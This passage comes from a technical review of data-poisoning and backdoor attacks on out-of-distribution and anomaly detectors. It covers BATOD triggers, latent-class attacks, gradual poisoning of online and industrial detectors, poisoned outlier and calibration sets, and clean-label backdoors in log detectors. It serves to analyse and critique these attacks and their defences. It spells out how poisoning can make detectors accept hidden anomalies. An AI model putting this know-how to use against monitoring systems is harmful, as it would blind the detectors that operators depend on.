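CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so access to 10% of them means 5,000 images. Half of the poisoned samples, 2,500, carry in-triggers. The other 2,500 carry out-triggers but require only 250 images, because each image appears under all ten labels. Together, the 5,000 poisoned samples make up 10% of the final training set.

That is the same rate as in the BadNets digit attack, and it is a lot of data. A supplier who provides a tenth of a dataset might be able to poison that much, but someone who can only post a few pictures online could not, unless the attack needed far fewer samples.

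The out-trigger method also needs more poisoned samples as the number of classes grows, because it uses one copy of each image per class. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred labels, so with the same division of the poison, the attacker could use only 25 different images for the out-triggers. With a thousand classes, 2,500 samples would cover only two images. A model that sees an out-trigger on so few images might memorise them and learn little about the trigger. The preprint's weakest undefended result is on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with this concern, although the difference from CIFAR-10 is small and could have other causes.

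### The reported damage

Taghavi and Mirzaei tested the attack on street scenes (Cityscapes), photographs of public figures (PubFig), brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and the two CIFAR datasets. Without any defence, they report these results:

| Dataset | Benign-AUC | Poisoned-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| PubFig | 97.9% | 2.7% |
| ADNI | 95.3% | 1.9% |
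| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 9.3% |

With BATOD's triggers on Cityscapes, a triggered outlier scores as more familiar than a triggered inlier in 97.7% of pairs (the AUC), compared with 55.3% for the BadNets trigger. The victim has little reason for suspicion from results on clean data, where BATOD's Benign-AUC on Cityscapes is higher than the BadNets-backdoored model's 79.8%.

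These numbers apply to an attacker who puts an in-trigger on every test image of an unknown object and an out-trigger on every test image of a known one. Few real attackers would want or be able to do that. Someone who wants an unknown object to be accepted as known needs only the in-trigger, and has no control over the other objects the camera sees.

A Poisoned-AUC near zero also does not prove that both errors occur. If every triggered sofa scores 0.95, every triggered car scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.8, the AUC is 0%, but the system still accepts all the cars, so the out-trigger has caused no rejections.

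Taghavi and Mirzaei also evaluate the attack with familiarity scores other than MSP. ODIN refines MSP by first altering the image slightly to raise the network's confidence, then dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax. KNN is the nearest-neighbour score introduced earlier. GMM (Gaussian mixture model) fits several bell-shaped distributions to the network's internal features and scores an input by the density of the region where its features fall.

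The in-trigger should also work against ODIN, KNN and GMM. ODIN uses the same logits as MSP, so a trigger that makes one logit dominate should raise both scores. KNN and GMM ignore the logits, but a network that has learned to give triggered images a known label will probably also place them near that class in its features. Fitting the score on the poisoned training set helps the attacker further, because that set contains 2,500 samples with in-triggers, and a sofa image with the trigger will have close neighbours among them.

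By the same reasoning, the out-trigger should do badly against KNN. The training set includes samples with out-triggers, so a triggered car would land near stored examples and look familiar. Their contradictory labels make no difference because the KNN score doesn't use labels. A low Poisoned-AUC under KNN would therefore suggest that either the reference examples came from clean data or the in-triggers caused most of the drop. An evaluation with feature-based scores should state which images served as the reference.

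### Would the triggers work without the poison?

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the preprint's tables contain no results for the same triggered images on a model trained on clean data. This control matters because perturbations can fool an unpoisoned network too.

There are strong reasons to want that comparison. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested perturbations that need no backdoor on a range of outlier detectors, including several built to resist them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they changed each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, which they judge too small to change what a person sees. Almost all of the detectors then did worse than chance. They attacked the inliers alone, the outliers alone and both together, so their experiments cover the same two directions as BATOD's triggers.

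Their attacker was stronger than BATOD's, however, because it computed the perturbations from the detector under attack and computed a new one for every image. BATOD computes its triggers from a surrogate and applies them to images they were not made for. Both differences should make its triggers less effective against a clean model.

Research on class labels suggests that perturbations may lose only a modest amount of their effect when used on a different classifier. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) used a network to generate perturbations meant to work on many images and tested them on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Perturbations developed against one classifier, VGG-19, produced an error rate of 61.2% on another, ResNet-101, which was only 5.4% lower than on VGG-19 itself. Neither classifier had a backdoor.

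Such results can make transfer look easier than it is, but this criticism does little to reduce the concern about BATOD. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that many supposedly blind attacks benefit from information the attacker should not have, such as the target's training dataset and its number of classes. BATOD's attacker legitimately has both, since it holds a tenth of the training data and must know every class to enter an image under each label.

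*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents an attack that uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, as its only surrogate, together with public images that may differ a lot from the target's data. It searches for universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. A perturbation that made any image look strongly like one class would also raise MSP, so it would work as an in-trigger even on an unpoisoned model.

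Some evidence suggests, however, that a perturbation can change an image's label without making the image look unknown. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) perturbed known images so that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would mislabel them. With thresholds set to accept 95% of clean inliers, the detectors generally rejected only a small share of the perturbed images. This was a mild test, though. The pixels could change by only 1/255, an eighth of the limit in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' main tests, and the perturbations targeted the label, whereas BATOD's target the familiarity score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise evaluations that attack the classifier instead of the detector, because such evaluations make detectors look more robust than they are.

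None of these studies shows what BATOD's triggers would do to a clean model. The poisoning probably adds something, since BadNets planted a reliable backdoor with a single bright pixel that had no effect of its own, and BATOD gives the model thousands of examples to learn from. But the poisoning could account for anything from very little of the effect to nearly all of it. If a clean Cityscapes detector fell from 84% to 60% under the same triggers, the poisoning would account for most of the reported fall to 2.3%. If the clean detector fell to 10%, the perturbations alone would cause nearly all of the fall, and the attacker could get almost the same result without poisoning.

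Inspecting the training data makes sense if the attack depends on poisoned data, but it would do almost nothing against perturbations that also fool clean models. Against those, a defender would do better to make the detector robust to small changes in its input.

The missing control also affects the comparison with earlier attacks. BadNets uses a fixed patch that is not optimised to change a familiarity score, while BATOD computes its patterns for that purpose and uses a separate trigger for each direction. The gap between 55.3% and 2.3% on Cityscapes therefore combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of better triggers. A fair baseline would apply BATOD's triggers to the model with the BadNets backdoor, or to one with no backdoor.

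### Tables that do not agree

In the preprint's ablations, Taghavi and Mirzaei remove parts of the attack to see what each contributes. The results for the most practical version, which uses only in-triggers, are inconsistent. One table gives a Poisoned-AUC of 19.8%, and another gives values between 2.5% and 3.6%.

The two results imply different contributions from the out-trigger. If in-triggers alone lower the AUC to about 3%, out-triggers can add almost nothing, and the elaborate procedure with copies under every label seems unnecessary for the headline result. If in-triggers alone lower it only to 19.8%, out-triggers account for a noticeable part of that result. A difference in the set-up may explain the discrepancy, but it remains unclear whether known objects are at risk.

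For unknown objects, the conflicting figures still support a common conclusion. Assume that only the outliers carry triggers and that the threshold accepts 95% of clean inliers. Let A be the share of triggered outliers that the system accepts. Whenever the system accepts an inlier and rejects an outlier, the inlier has the higher score, so

AUC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − A), and therefore A ≥ 1 − AUC / 0.95

An AUC of 19.8% means that the system accepts at least 79% of the triggered outliers. The minimum is 96% for an AUC of 3.6% and 97% for an AUC of 2.5%. If either table is right, the in-trigger gets most unknown objects past a reasonable threshold. The poisoning may not be responsible, however, because a perturbation that fooled clean models would produce the same figures.

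No similar calculation is possible for the out-trigger, because the headline results compare triggered inliers only with triggered outliers.

Another ablation replaces the discriminator with random choice, and the attack works almost as well. An attacker can therefore drop that network and put any in-trigger on any unknown object, which makes the attack simpler than its description suggests. The result also shows that the triggers are largely interchangeable. The model may have learned a general response to them during training, or they may be universal perturbations, which work on most images and most models without any poisoning. This ablation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

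Another problem is the preprint's threshold for uncertainty. BATOD uses an MSP of 0.5 as the boundary between known and unknown. Mirzaei and colleagues use the same value to set the strength of their scanner's perturbation, but they treat it as adjustable and test alternatives. An MSP of 0.5 corresponds to complete uncertainty for a classifier with two classes, but with ten classes, complete uncertainty is 0.1. If a ten-class model gives one class a probability of 0.51 and divides the rest equally, that class is about nine times as probable as any other.

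The same MSP of 0.5 also represents a different degree of confidence in each dataset. If the other logits are all equal, the top logit must lead by ln(K − 1) for MSP to reach 0.5, which is 1.1 with four classes, 2.2 with ten and 4.6 with a hundred. On CIFAR-10, an inlier that an out-trigger has pushed down to just above 0.5 still scores far above the 0.1 of a uniform prediction, and many clean outliers may score lower. Training on contradictory labels has a target of 0.1, so it could push the score down further. But whether a triggered inlier fell below the detector's threshold would depend on where its designers set it using clean data.

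The most troubling irregularity is in the results after defences, where the figures for performance on clean inputs recur across datasets, and some appear in both the AUC and accuracy tables. AUC and accuracy measure different things, though their values may occasionally match by chance. If such figures were spread evenly over ten percentage points and rounded to one decimal place, two would match about once in a hundred times, so several matches would be very unlikely. Someone may have copied values from one table into another by mistake.

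These repeats don't directly contradict the undefended results, which were measured separately, but they make individual numbers in the preprint harder to trust, especially since the two in-trigger ablations also conflict. Still, the undefended Poisoned-AUCs show the same pattern on all five datasets, and the mechanism is plausible. It is reasonable to conclude that BATOD's triggers can badly disrupt a familiarity score when the attacker adds them to images digitally. There is less support for the claim that a data supplier can cause this disruption through poisoning, and even less for the claim that known objects would be rejected.

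### Related work since the preprint

No independent group appears to have published a replication of BATOD as of October 2026. The scanner paper cites the attack but shares both of BATOD's authors, so it is not an independent check. Mirzaei and colleagues released the scanner's code, which should give anyone attempting a replication a starting point for the distorted inliers and the perturbations of MSP.

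Several later studies poison a classifier with images from outside its known classes, usually without adding a trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes a kind of control that BATOD lacks. Its backdoor consists of images from an outside class that the poisoned model assigns to one of its known classes. The researchers fed the same images to clean models and checked how often the images activated that known class. They also tested both kinds of model on other outliers. Even within a clean model, outliers activated some classes much more readily than others, so a high success rate for one class may partly reflect how that class behaved before poisoning.

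Many of the poisoned models also tended to assign unknown images from outside the backdoor class to the target class. The researchers compare the target class to one that detects outliers. BATOD could have a similar effect. If its poisoned samples include distorted images under known labels, the model might learn to associate those labels with distortion as well as with the trigger, and start accepting strange images that carry no trigger. BATOD's high Benign-AUCs suggest that this did not happen on a large scale with the outliers in its tests. A tester could check for it by counting how many clean outliers the model assigns to each class.

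Two attacks on federated learning resemble the false-acceptance half of BATOD. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker controls some of the participants who jointly train a model. Each malicious participant replaces part of its local data with unlabelled outside images and assigns them all one known label. Replacing 30% of the data is often enough for its local model to learn the association. This attacker is stronger than BATOD's because it also controls the malicious participants' training. The basic version of the attack is conspicuous because training on outside images makes the malicious models' updates differ from honest ones in both size and direction. Two existing defences that filter updates, FLAME and MKrum, kept its success rate low.

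*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) includes a similar backdoor, in which examples of a class missing from the honest participants' data receive a known label. The paper describes it as probably the stealthiest of its three types, because developers don't consider samples from such a class. A developer testing the finished model therefore has no reason to include that class, but a server that compares participants' updates can still notice that some differ.

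These attacks make particular unknown inputs pass as known, but none of them makes known inputs look unknown. They also don't need to perturb the input, so the objection that the trigger might fool any network doesn't apply to them in the same way. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) takes the same approach in centralised training, where mislabelled samples of an undeclared class lead the classifier to treat that class as part of a known one.

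## Poisoning that moves the boundary without a trigger

An attacker who relies on a trigger must get it into the input every time they want to disguise something. They can avoid this by poisoning the training data with the unknown object itself. If enough photographs of sofas enter the street dataset under the label "road sign", the model learns to accept any sofa as a road sign. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), Yang, Miller and Kesidis call this a latent-class attack, because the training set contains a hidden class without its own label. They suggest that it could defeat access control or make a system classify a foe as a friend.

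A BadNets-style attacker uses a trigger to choose when the backdoor fires. A latent-class attack has no trigger and affects every object in the target class, such as every sofa on a road, so operators have more chances to notice it. However, nobody has to attach anything to the sofa, and neither a search for trigger patterns nor an accuracy test will detect the attack.

### How well the model absorbs the hidden class

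Yang and colleagues used datasets with ten classes, treating nine as known and one as hidden. They labeled every training image of the hidden class as one of the known classes, the target. They trained one attacked model for each of the 90 possible pairs of hidden and target classes on CIFAR-10, and another 90 on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They counted a success whenever the target class scored highest for a new image of the hidden class.

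On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.4% of such images. Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for clean models. On the Tiny ImageNet subset, the success rate was 77.2% and accuracy was 72.6%, against 74.0% for clean models. Both success rates are close to the corresponding accuracy, which suggests that the models learned the hidden class about as well as the known ones.

Even without poisoning, a model would put some hidden images in the target class. For example, a model trained on dogs but not cats would classify many cats as dogs. But a clean model must assign each hidden image to one of the nine known classes, so its rates for the nine possible targets add up to 100% and average 11.1%. The attacked models average 93.4% and 77.2%, so the poisoning must account for most of the effect.

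However, the experiments used a very large amount of poisoned data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so relabelling a whole class as "truck" puts 5,000 real trucks and 5,000 frogs under one label. Anyone who looked at a dozen of those images would see the problem. The attack's definition allows the attacker to use only part of the hidden class, but the experiments do not show how the success rate falls with fewer poisoned images.

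The classifier in these experiments also has no rejection threshold. It must assign every image to a known class, so a successful attack shows only that it assigned the frog the attacker's label. A system with a threshold on MSP would probably accept the frog too, because training on 5,000 frogs labelled "truck" should make the model confident about them. With a nearest-neighbour score, the result would again depend on the reference images, and a frog might still score as an outlier against a trusted set of real trucks.

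### Searching a model for an absorbed class

The idea that an absorbed class keeps features of its own is the basis of LC-CSO, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose alongside the attack. It is meant for a defender who has the finished model and a few clean images of each known class, but neither the training data nor any example of the hidden class. They used 30 clean images per class. The method works as follows:

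1. For each known class, the defender learns a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the network's internal features. The mask keeps the features that the network needs to recognise the class. The average of the masked features over the clean images gives a typical direction μₖ for class k.
2. The defender starts from a random image z and adjusts it to minimise C(z) + β·H(z). Here C(z) is the average similarity between the features of z and the known classes' directions, counting negative similarities as zero. H(z) is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when the network is confident.
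3. The defender repeats the search from 64 random starting points and keeps the images that the network classifies with high confidence.
4. If the lowest C(z) among these images falls below a set limit, the defender flags the model. The class that the network assigns to that image is the suspected target.

A clean model can give a confident label to an image that resembles no known class, though ideally it would not. Hendrycks and Gimpel's clean digit classifier, for example, was confident even about random noise. The detector can still work if attacked models allow a markedly lower C(z) than clean ones, and the results suggest that they often do. The comparison includes two detectors built for ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that sends images to one class, and MM-BD looks for a class that can outscore the others by an unusually wide margin.

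| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Tiny ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The AUC here is roughly the probability that a detector rates an attacked model as more suspicious than a clean one. Yang and colleagues credited a detection only if the detector also named the right target class. A detector that guessed would rarely name the right class, which may be why Neural Cleanse scores below 0.5.

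With only ten clean models per dataset, a single one that looked more suspicious than every attacked model would by itself lower the AUC by 0.10. The lead over Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 is too large for one model to explain, but smaller differences are weak evidence, such as the AUC of 0.85 with β set to zero compared with 0.89 at the chosen value. A detector with an AUC of 0.77 would also be hard to use in practice, because a defender with a single model has to choose a limit for C(z) and accept many false alarms or missed attacks.

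When LC-CSO's search builds z from smooth, low-frequency patterns, the result can resemble the hidden class, an advantage that the AUC does not measure. On CIFAR-10, models that had absorbed aeroplanes often produced cross shapes like a fuselage with wings. A defender who saw those shapes in a model for road vehicles would have reason to test it on aeroplanes.

### Detectors that keep learning

The latent-class attacker needs false labels, but an attacker can poison a detector that updates itself on the inputs it accepts just by sending it inputs, because acceptance serves as the label. Researchers studied this problem early, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) noted that previous work on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors.

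Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest detectors. It stores the average c of the normal data and flags any input farther than a radius r from c, so the accepted inputs form a ball around c. Each accepted input updates the average, which lets the detector follow gradual changes in what is normal.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A outside the ball. The best strategy is to send the point on the edge of the ball nearest to A. The detector accepts it and the centre moves slightly towards A, so the next point can lie slightly further out. Suppose the centre starts at 0, the radius is 1 and each new point has a weight of 1/100 in the average. The first poisoned point is at 1.00 and moves the centre to 0.01. The second is at 1.01 and moves it to 0.02. If A is at 1.5, the detector accepts it once the centre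 reaches 0.5, after 50 points.

With a fixed weight of 1/n per point, the centre moves i/n radii after i poisoned points. If the detector instead remembers everything it has accepted, each new point counts for less than the last, and the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n). The difference is small for a nearby target and very large for a distant one, as these figures for n = 100 show:

| Position of A, in radii | Shift needed | Points, fixed weight | Points, unlimited memory |
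|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 50 | about 65 |
| 4 | 3 | 300 | about 1,900 |
| 6 | 5 | 500 | about 14,700 |

Unlimited memory is poor protection in practice, because a detector that hardly moves for an attacker hardly moves for genuine changes either. Kloft and Laskov found a stronger limit in the honest traffic. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming points and D the current shift in radii. A poisoned point moves the centre outwards by 1/n, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

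D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The attacker would need a third of all traffic to move the boundary out to a point 1.5 radii from the original centre.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points, which may stop being true as the ball moves. With the centre at 0.5, an honest input at −0.8 is 1.3 radii away, so the detector rejects it. Rejected points no longer pull the centre back, so the attack would speed up. But they also raise the false-alarm rate, which the operators can watch. Kloft and Laskov show that the attacker gains little if the system restores a safe version and stops learning whenever that rate exceeds a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic, their bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

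Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on real web requests and 20 types of exploit. An attacker with full control of the traffic had to replace at most 35% of the 250 training points. With honest traffic mixed in, the calculated share the attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. In a simulation with one exploit, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%. These shares are low because the exploits started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's ball. The attacker also knew the detector's exact state throughout. Kloft and Laskov justify this assumption by arguing that an attacker can eavesdrop on the same traffic.

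Two earlier papers targeted a different detector, which uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which a network's traffic normally varies and flags whatever does not fit them. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had a compromised node send irregular junk traffic so that PCA would treat variation along the attacker's route as normal. On data from the Abilene research network, the detector missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks before poisoning and 24% after a week of junk that added an average of 10% to traffic on the affected links. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", the junk grew by 5% a week for three weeks, giving the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) described three poisoning schemes and a defence.

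### Gradual poisoning of industrial detectors

Researchers later applied the slow attack to neural networks that monitor industrial plants. Such a network is typically an autoencoder, which compresses sensor readings and reconstructs them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold. Because plants change over time, operators retrain the network on recent data that caused no alarm.

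*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a dataset from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a false level without setting off the alarm, for instance to make a tank overflow. The attacker first feeds in milder versions of the false signal, each small enough to go undetected, and lets the network retrain on them.

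When the network processed two readings at a time, an attacker taking the largest steps that passed concealed all seven of the chosen sensor attacks, using between 1 and 11 poisoned stretches of data. With 30 readings at a time, the attacker concealed six of the seven and needed up to 39 stretches. Kravchik and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three, and found that lower thresholds made many attacks fail. They also found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset, so some attacks succeeded because the detector was looser than it needed to be. Such settings could explain why the two papers disagree.

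*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant because its controllers react to false sensor readings, which a recorded dataset cannot reproduce. The poisoning was meant to hide four attacks that each force the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts for these attacks. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, it raised 71 alerts for the second attack, immediately before the shutdown, and none for the others.

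To keep the poison from shutting the plant down too early, the attacker had to train one model to predict how the plant would react and another to choose safe moments. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues used synthetic signals to test poison computed for an autoencoder against a convolutional network, the attack failed in all 70 configurations. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths side by side also made poisoning harder. For the larger of two false signals, the attacker needed 5 to 8 samples against either detector alone and 62 against the pair.

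None of these detectors works on images, and a centroid is far simpler than a deep network. In principle, though, the attacks also apply to any camera system that retrains on the inputs it has accepted, because its acceptance decisions determine what it learns next.

### Poisoning the examples of the unknown

Many image detectors learn from outliers as well as inliers. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, the designers add an auxiliary set of images from outside the known classes. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) gives the training objective as

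L = (average classification loss on known images) + λ · (average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ on outliers)

The second term is the same loss that BATOD imposes through its contradictory copies, and here it trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. The weight λ sets how much this term contributes to the total loss.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have deliberately poisoned such an auxiliary set, so possible attacks have to be inferred from the objective. The simplest is to hide known objects among the outliers. The auxiliary set directly provides the "unknown" label that BATOD has to imitate, so BATOD's 2,500 out-trigger samples could be 2,500 different images instead of 250, with no conflicting labels to reveal them.

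The attacker may not even need a trigger. Suppose that ordinary photographs of cyclists appear in both sets and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. Let w be the total weight of the cyclists in the outlier set, relative to those in the training set. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "cyclist" a probability of

p = (1 + w/K) / (1 + w)

With four classes and equal weights, this is 0.625, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would reject cyclists. The same system would reject them whenever w exceeds about 0.36. The number of images the attacker needs depends on how common the class is. With λ = 0.5, if cyclists make up a quarter of the training set, they must make up about 18% of the outlier set. If they make up 1% of the training set, about 0.7% of the outlier set is enough. Rare classes would therefore be the easiest to attack, and setting the threshold to accept 95% of clean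 inliers overall would not reveal the damage to a class that makes up 1% of them. A real network would fit the two sets less exactly, so these figures only indicate the scale.

Known objects get into auxiliary sets by accident. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) points out that outlier exposure assumes every auxiliary image is an outlier, and that guaranteeing this takes human checking. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) attributes the method's weaker results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to such overlap. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) proposes a training objective that tolerates a mixed set. Its tolerance of accidental overlap does not show that it is safe against an attacker, who could concentrate all the misplaced images on one class.

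False acceptance is harder to cause this way, because every example in the auxiliary set trains the model to be less confident. An attacker could still supply outliers from which the model learns little. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector for CIFAR-10 reached an AUC of 87.3% with ImageNet pictures as the training outliers, but only 64.4% with random noise. For brain scans, the figures were 69.3% and 45.3%. However, useless outliers would weaken the detector for every unknown object, and a test on clean outliers would probably expose that.

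Some newer methods gather unlabelled images during use, a mixture of known and unknown objects, and try to pick out the unknown ones to serve as outliers. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) selects images whose projection onto the top singular vector exceeds a threshold, then trains a classifier to separate them from the labelled known images. Anyone who can put objects in front of the cameras can contribute to the unlabelled data.

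The first step resembles the PCA detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked. In principle, an attacker could add so many strange images of one kind that the chosen direction turns towards them and sofas no longer stand out. The system would then lose the chance to learn that sofas are unknown, although it would not learn that they are normal. *Medix* (2025) selects its outliers with medians, which are less sensitive than averages to a few extreme values. But it is designed for natural mixtures, and no published work appears to have tested either method on a deliberately poisoned mixture.

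### Poisoning the data that set the threshold

An attacker could also alter the images used to choose the threshold, without changing the model. Suppose the designers score 1,000 clean inliers and set the threshold at the 50th-lowest score, so the system accepts about 95% of inliers. An attacker who replaces 40 of the higher-scoring images with ones that score very low moves the threshold down to what was the 10th-lowest score. The system then rejects only about 1% of real inliers and accepts every outlier that scores between the new and old thresholds. If the attacker instead replaces the 40 lowest-scoring images with high-scoring ones, the threshold rises to what was the 90th-lowest score, and the system rejects about 9% of inliers. The attacker needs few images because only those near the bottom of the ranking determine the threshold.

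There also appears to be no published attack of this kind on an open-set threshold. The closest work is on conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels and uses a calibration set to decide how large that set must be to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an adversary who changes up to k calibration examples, each within fixed limits, to shift the cut-off so that the sets omit the true label more often. It then calculates how often the sets would still contain the true label under the worst such change. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) covers poisoning of both the training and calibration data, and requires that an attacker can neither remove a class from a prediction set nor add one. Both papers offer guarantees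 for sets of known labels. A designer who wanted similar protection for a rejection threshold would also have to bound how many unknown inputs a shifted threshold lets in, and that bound can't be calculated from calibration data that contains only inliers.

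## Backdoors in anomaly detectors trained mostly on normal data

An anomaly detector trained mostly on normal data learns where normal data lie and flags anything too far away. It doesn't learn separate classes, so a backdoor has to make an anomaly look normal instead of getting it assigned to the wrong class.

### Distance from a centre

Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced two widely used detectors of this kind, Deep SVDD in 2018 and DeepSAD in 2020. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) uses a neural network f to turn each input into a point, and training pulls the points of normal inputs towards a centre c. Cheng and Yuan (2024), in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, give the loss as

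L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + λ‖θ‖²

Here N is the number of training inputs, θ are the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input x is its squared distance from the centre, s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖², and the detector flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. This loss has no term that pushes anomalies away from c, because the training data are supposed to contain none. Detection therefore depends on the network mapping unfamiliar inputs far from c without being trained to do so.

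DeepSAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection) adds some labelled examples. With n unlabelled inputs and m labelled ones, the loss in Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, is

L = 1/(n+m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + η/(n+m) · Σⱼ (‖f(xⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first sum runs over the unlabelled inputs, which the method treats as normal. The second runs over the labelled inputs, where y is +1 for normal inputs and −1 for abnormal ones. η sets the weight of the second sum. The exponent −1 inverts the squared distance, so the loss falls as a labelled anomaly moves away from the centre.

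Suppose the network maps pictures of machine parts to points on a plane, with c at (0, 0) and τ = 1. An undamaged part at (0.3, 0.4) has a score of 0.25, and the detector accepts it. A cracked part at (3, 4) has a score of 25, and the detector flags it. If both are labelled, the undamaged part adds 0.25 to the second sum and the cracked part adds 0.04. A labelled cracked part at (0.3, 0.4) would add 4, and training would push it away from c.

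### A region instead of a target class

To hide a crack, the attacker's trigger has to move the cracked part's point anywhere inside the circle of radius 1. A shortcut that works on a classifier may fail here. Adding a constant to the "road sign" logit makes any picture look more like a road sign to the classifier, but adding a constant to a point's position helps only if the point starts on the right side. A trigger that shifts every point by (−3, −4) moves the crack to the centre, but it also moves a dented part from (−4, 3) to (−7, −1), which doubles its score from 25 to 50. To hide every kind of defect, the trigger must make the network ignore most of the rest of the picture. For example, a trigger that multiplies every position by 0.1 would give the crack and the dent a score of 0.25 each.

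Making a sound part look defective should be easier than the reverse. In the example, a shift of more than 2 in any direction moves every accepted point outside the circle. An attacker could train DeepSAD to produce such a shift by labelling triggered pictures of sound parts as abnormal, but Deep SVDD has no such label. The attacks below all aim to hide anomalies.

The attacker also has no labels to change in a purely one-class detector, because every training example counts as normal. The equivalent of a dirty-label attack is therefore to add real anomalies with the trigger to the training set. In the clean-label equivalent, the attacker puts the trigger only on normal examples and hopes that it will later work on anomalies the model has never seen.

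### Blind positions in a computer log

Cheng and Yuan chose a clean-label attack because simple rules could filter real anomalies out of the training data. They target detectors for sequential data, such as computer log entries. The attacker is a dishonest training provider, and the victim keeps a validation set that the provider never sees.

The provider makes many copies of a normal sequence, replacing only the entries at a few chosen positions with other normal entries. Suppose a routine start-up log has 40 entries and the provider varies entry 12 in 200 copies. A detector trained to place all 200 copies near the centre learns that entry 12 matters little when the other 39 entries match the log. The attacker can later put an abnormal entry in this blind position. The unchanged part of the sequence acts as the trigger.

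The provider also adds two terms to the Deep SVDD loss:

L′ = L + α‖cₚ − c‖ − βI

The first term pulls cₚ, the centre of the altered sequences, towards c. A sequence near the middle of the accepted region can move further before leaving it than one near the edge, so it can contain more abnormal entries and still be accepted. The quantity I estimates the mutual information between the altered sequences and their originals, which measures how well the network's output for one predicts its output for the other. Raising it keeps the output for each altered sequence related to the output for its original.

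The researchers tested the attack on logs from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird. They made 10,000 altered sequences, each with six blind positions, from 50 normal sequences of 40 entries, and added them to 90,000 ordinary sequences. They attacked two detectors, Deep SVDD and OC4Seq, which applies the same idea to both whole sequences and short stretches of them.

Three of the four backdoored detectors did slightly better on clean data than their clean counterparts, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found. For Deep SVDD, F1 rose from 93.9% to 95.2% on BlueGene/L and from 95.5% to 95.6% on Thunderbird. OC4Seq's F1 on Thunderbird fell from 82.6% to 79.7%, and it missed 147 of the 500 anomalies in the test set, compared with 86 for the clean detector. A victim who knew what performance to expect might notice the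 drop on the private validation set.

The clean detectors also missed many of the attack sequences, especially those with few abnormal entries. For Deep SVDD on Thunderbird, these are the shares that a detector without a backdoor classified as normal:

| Abnormal entries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
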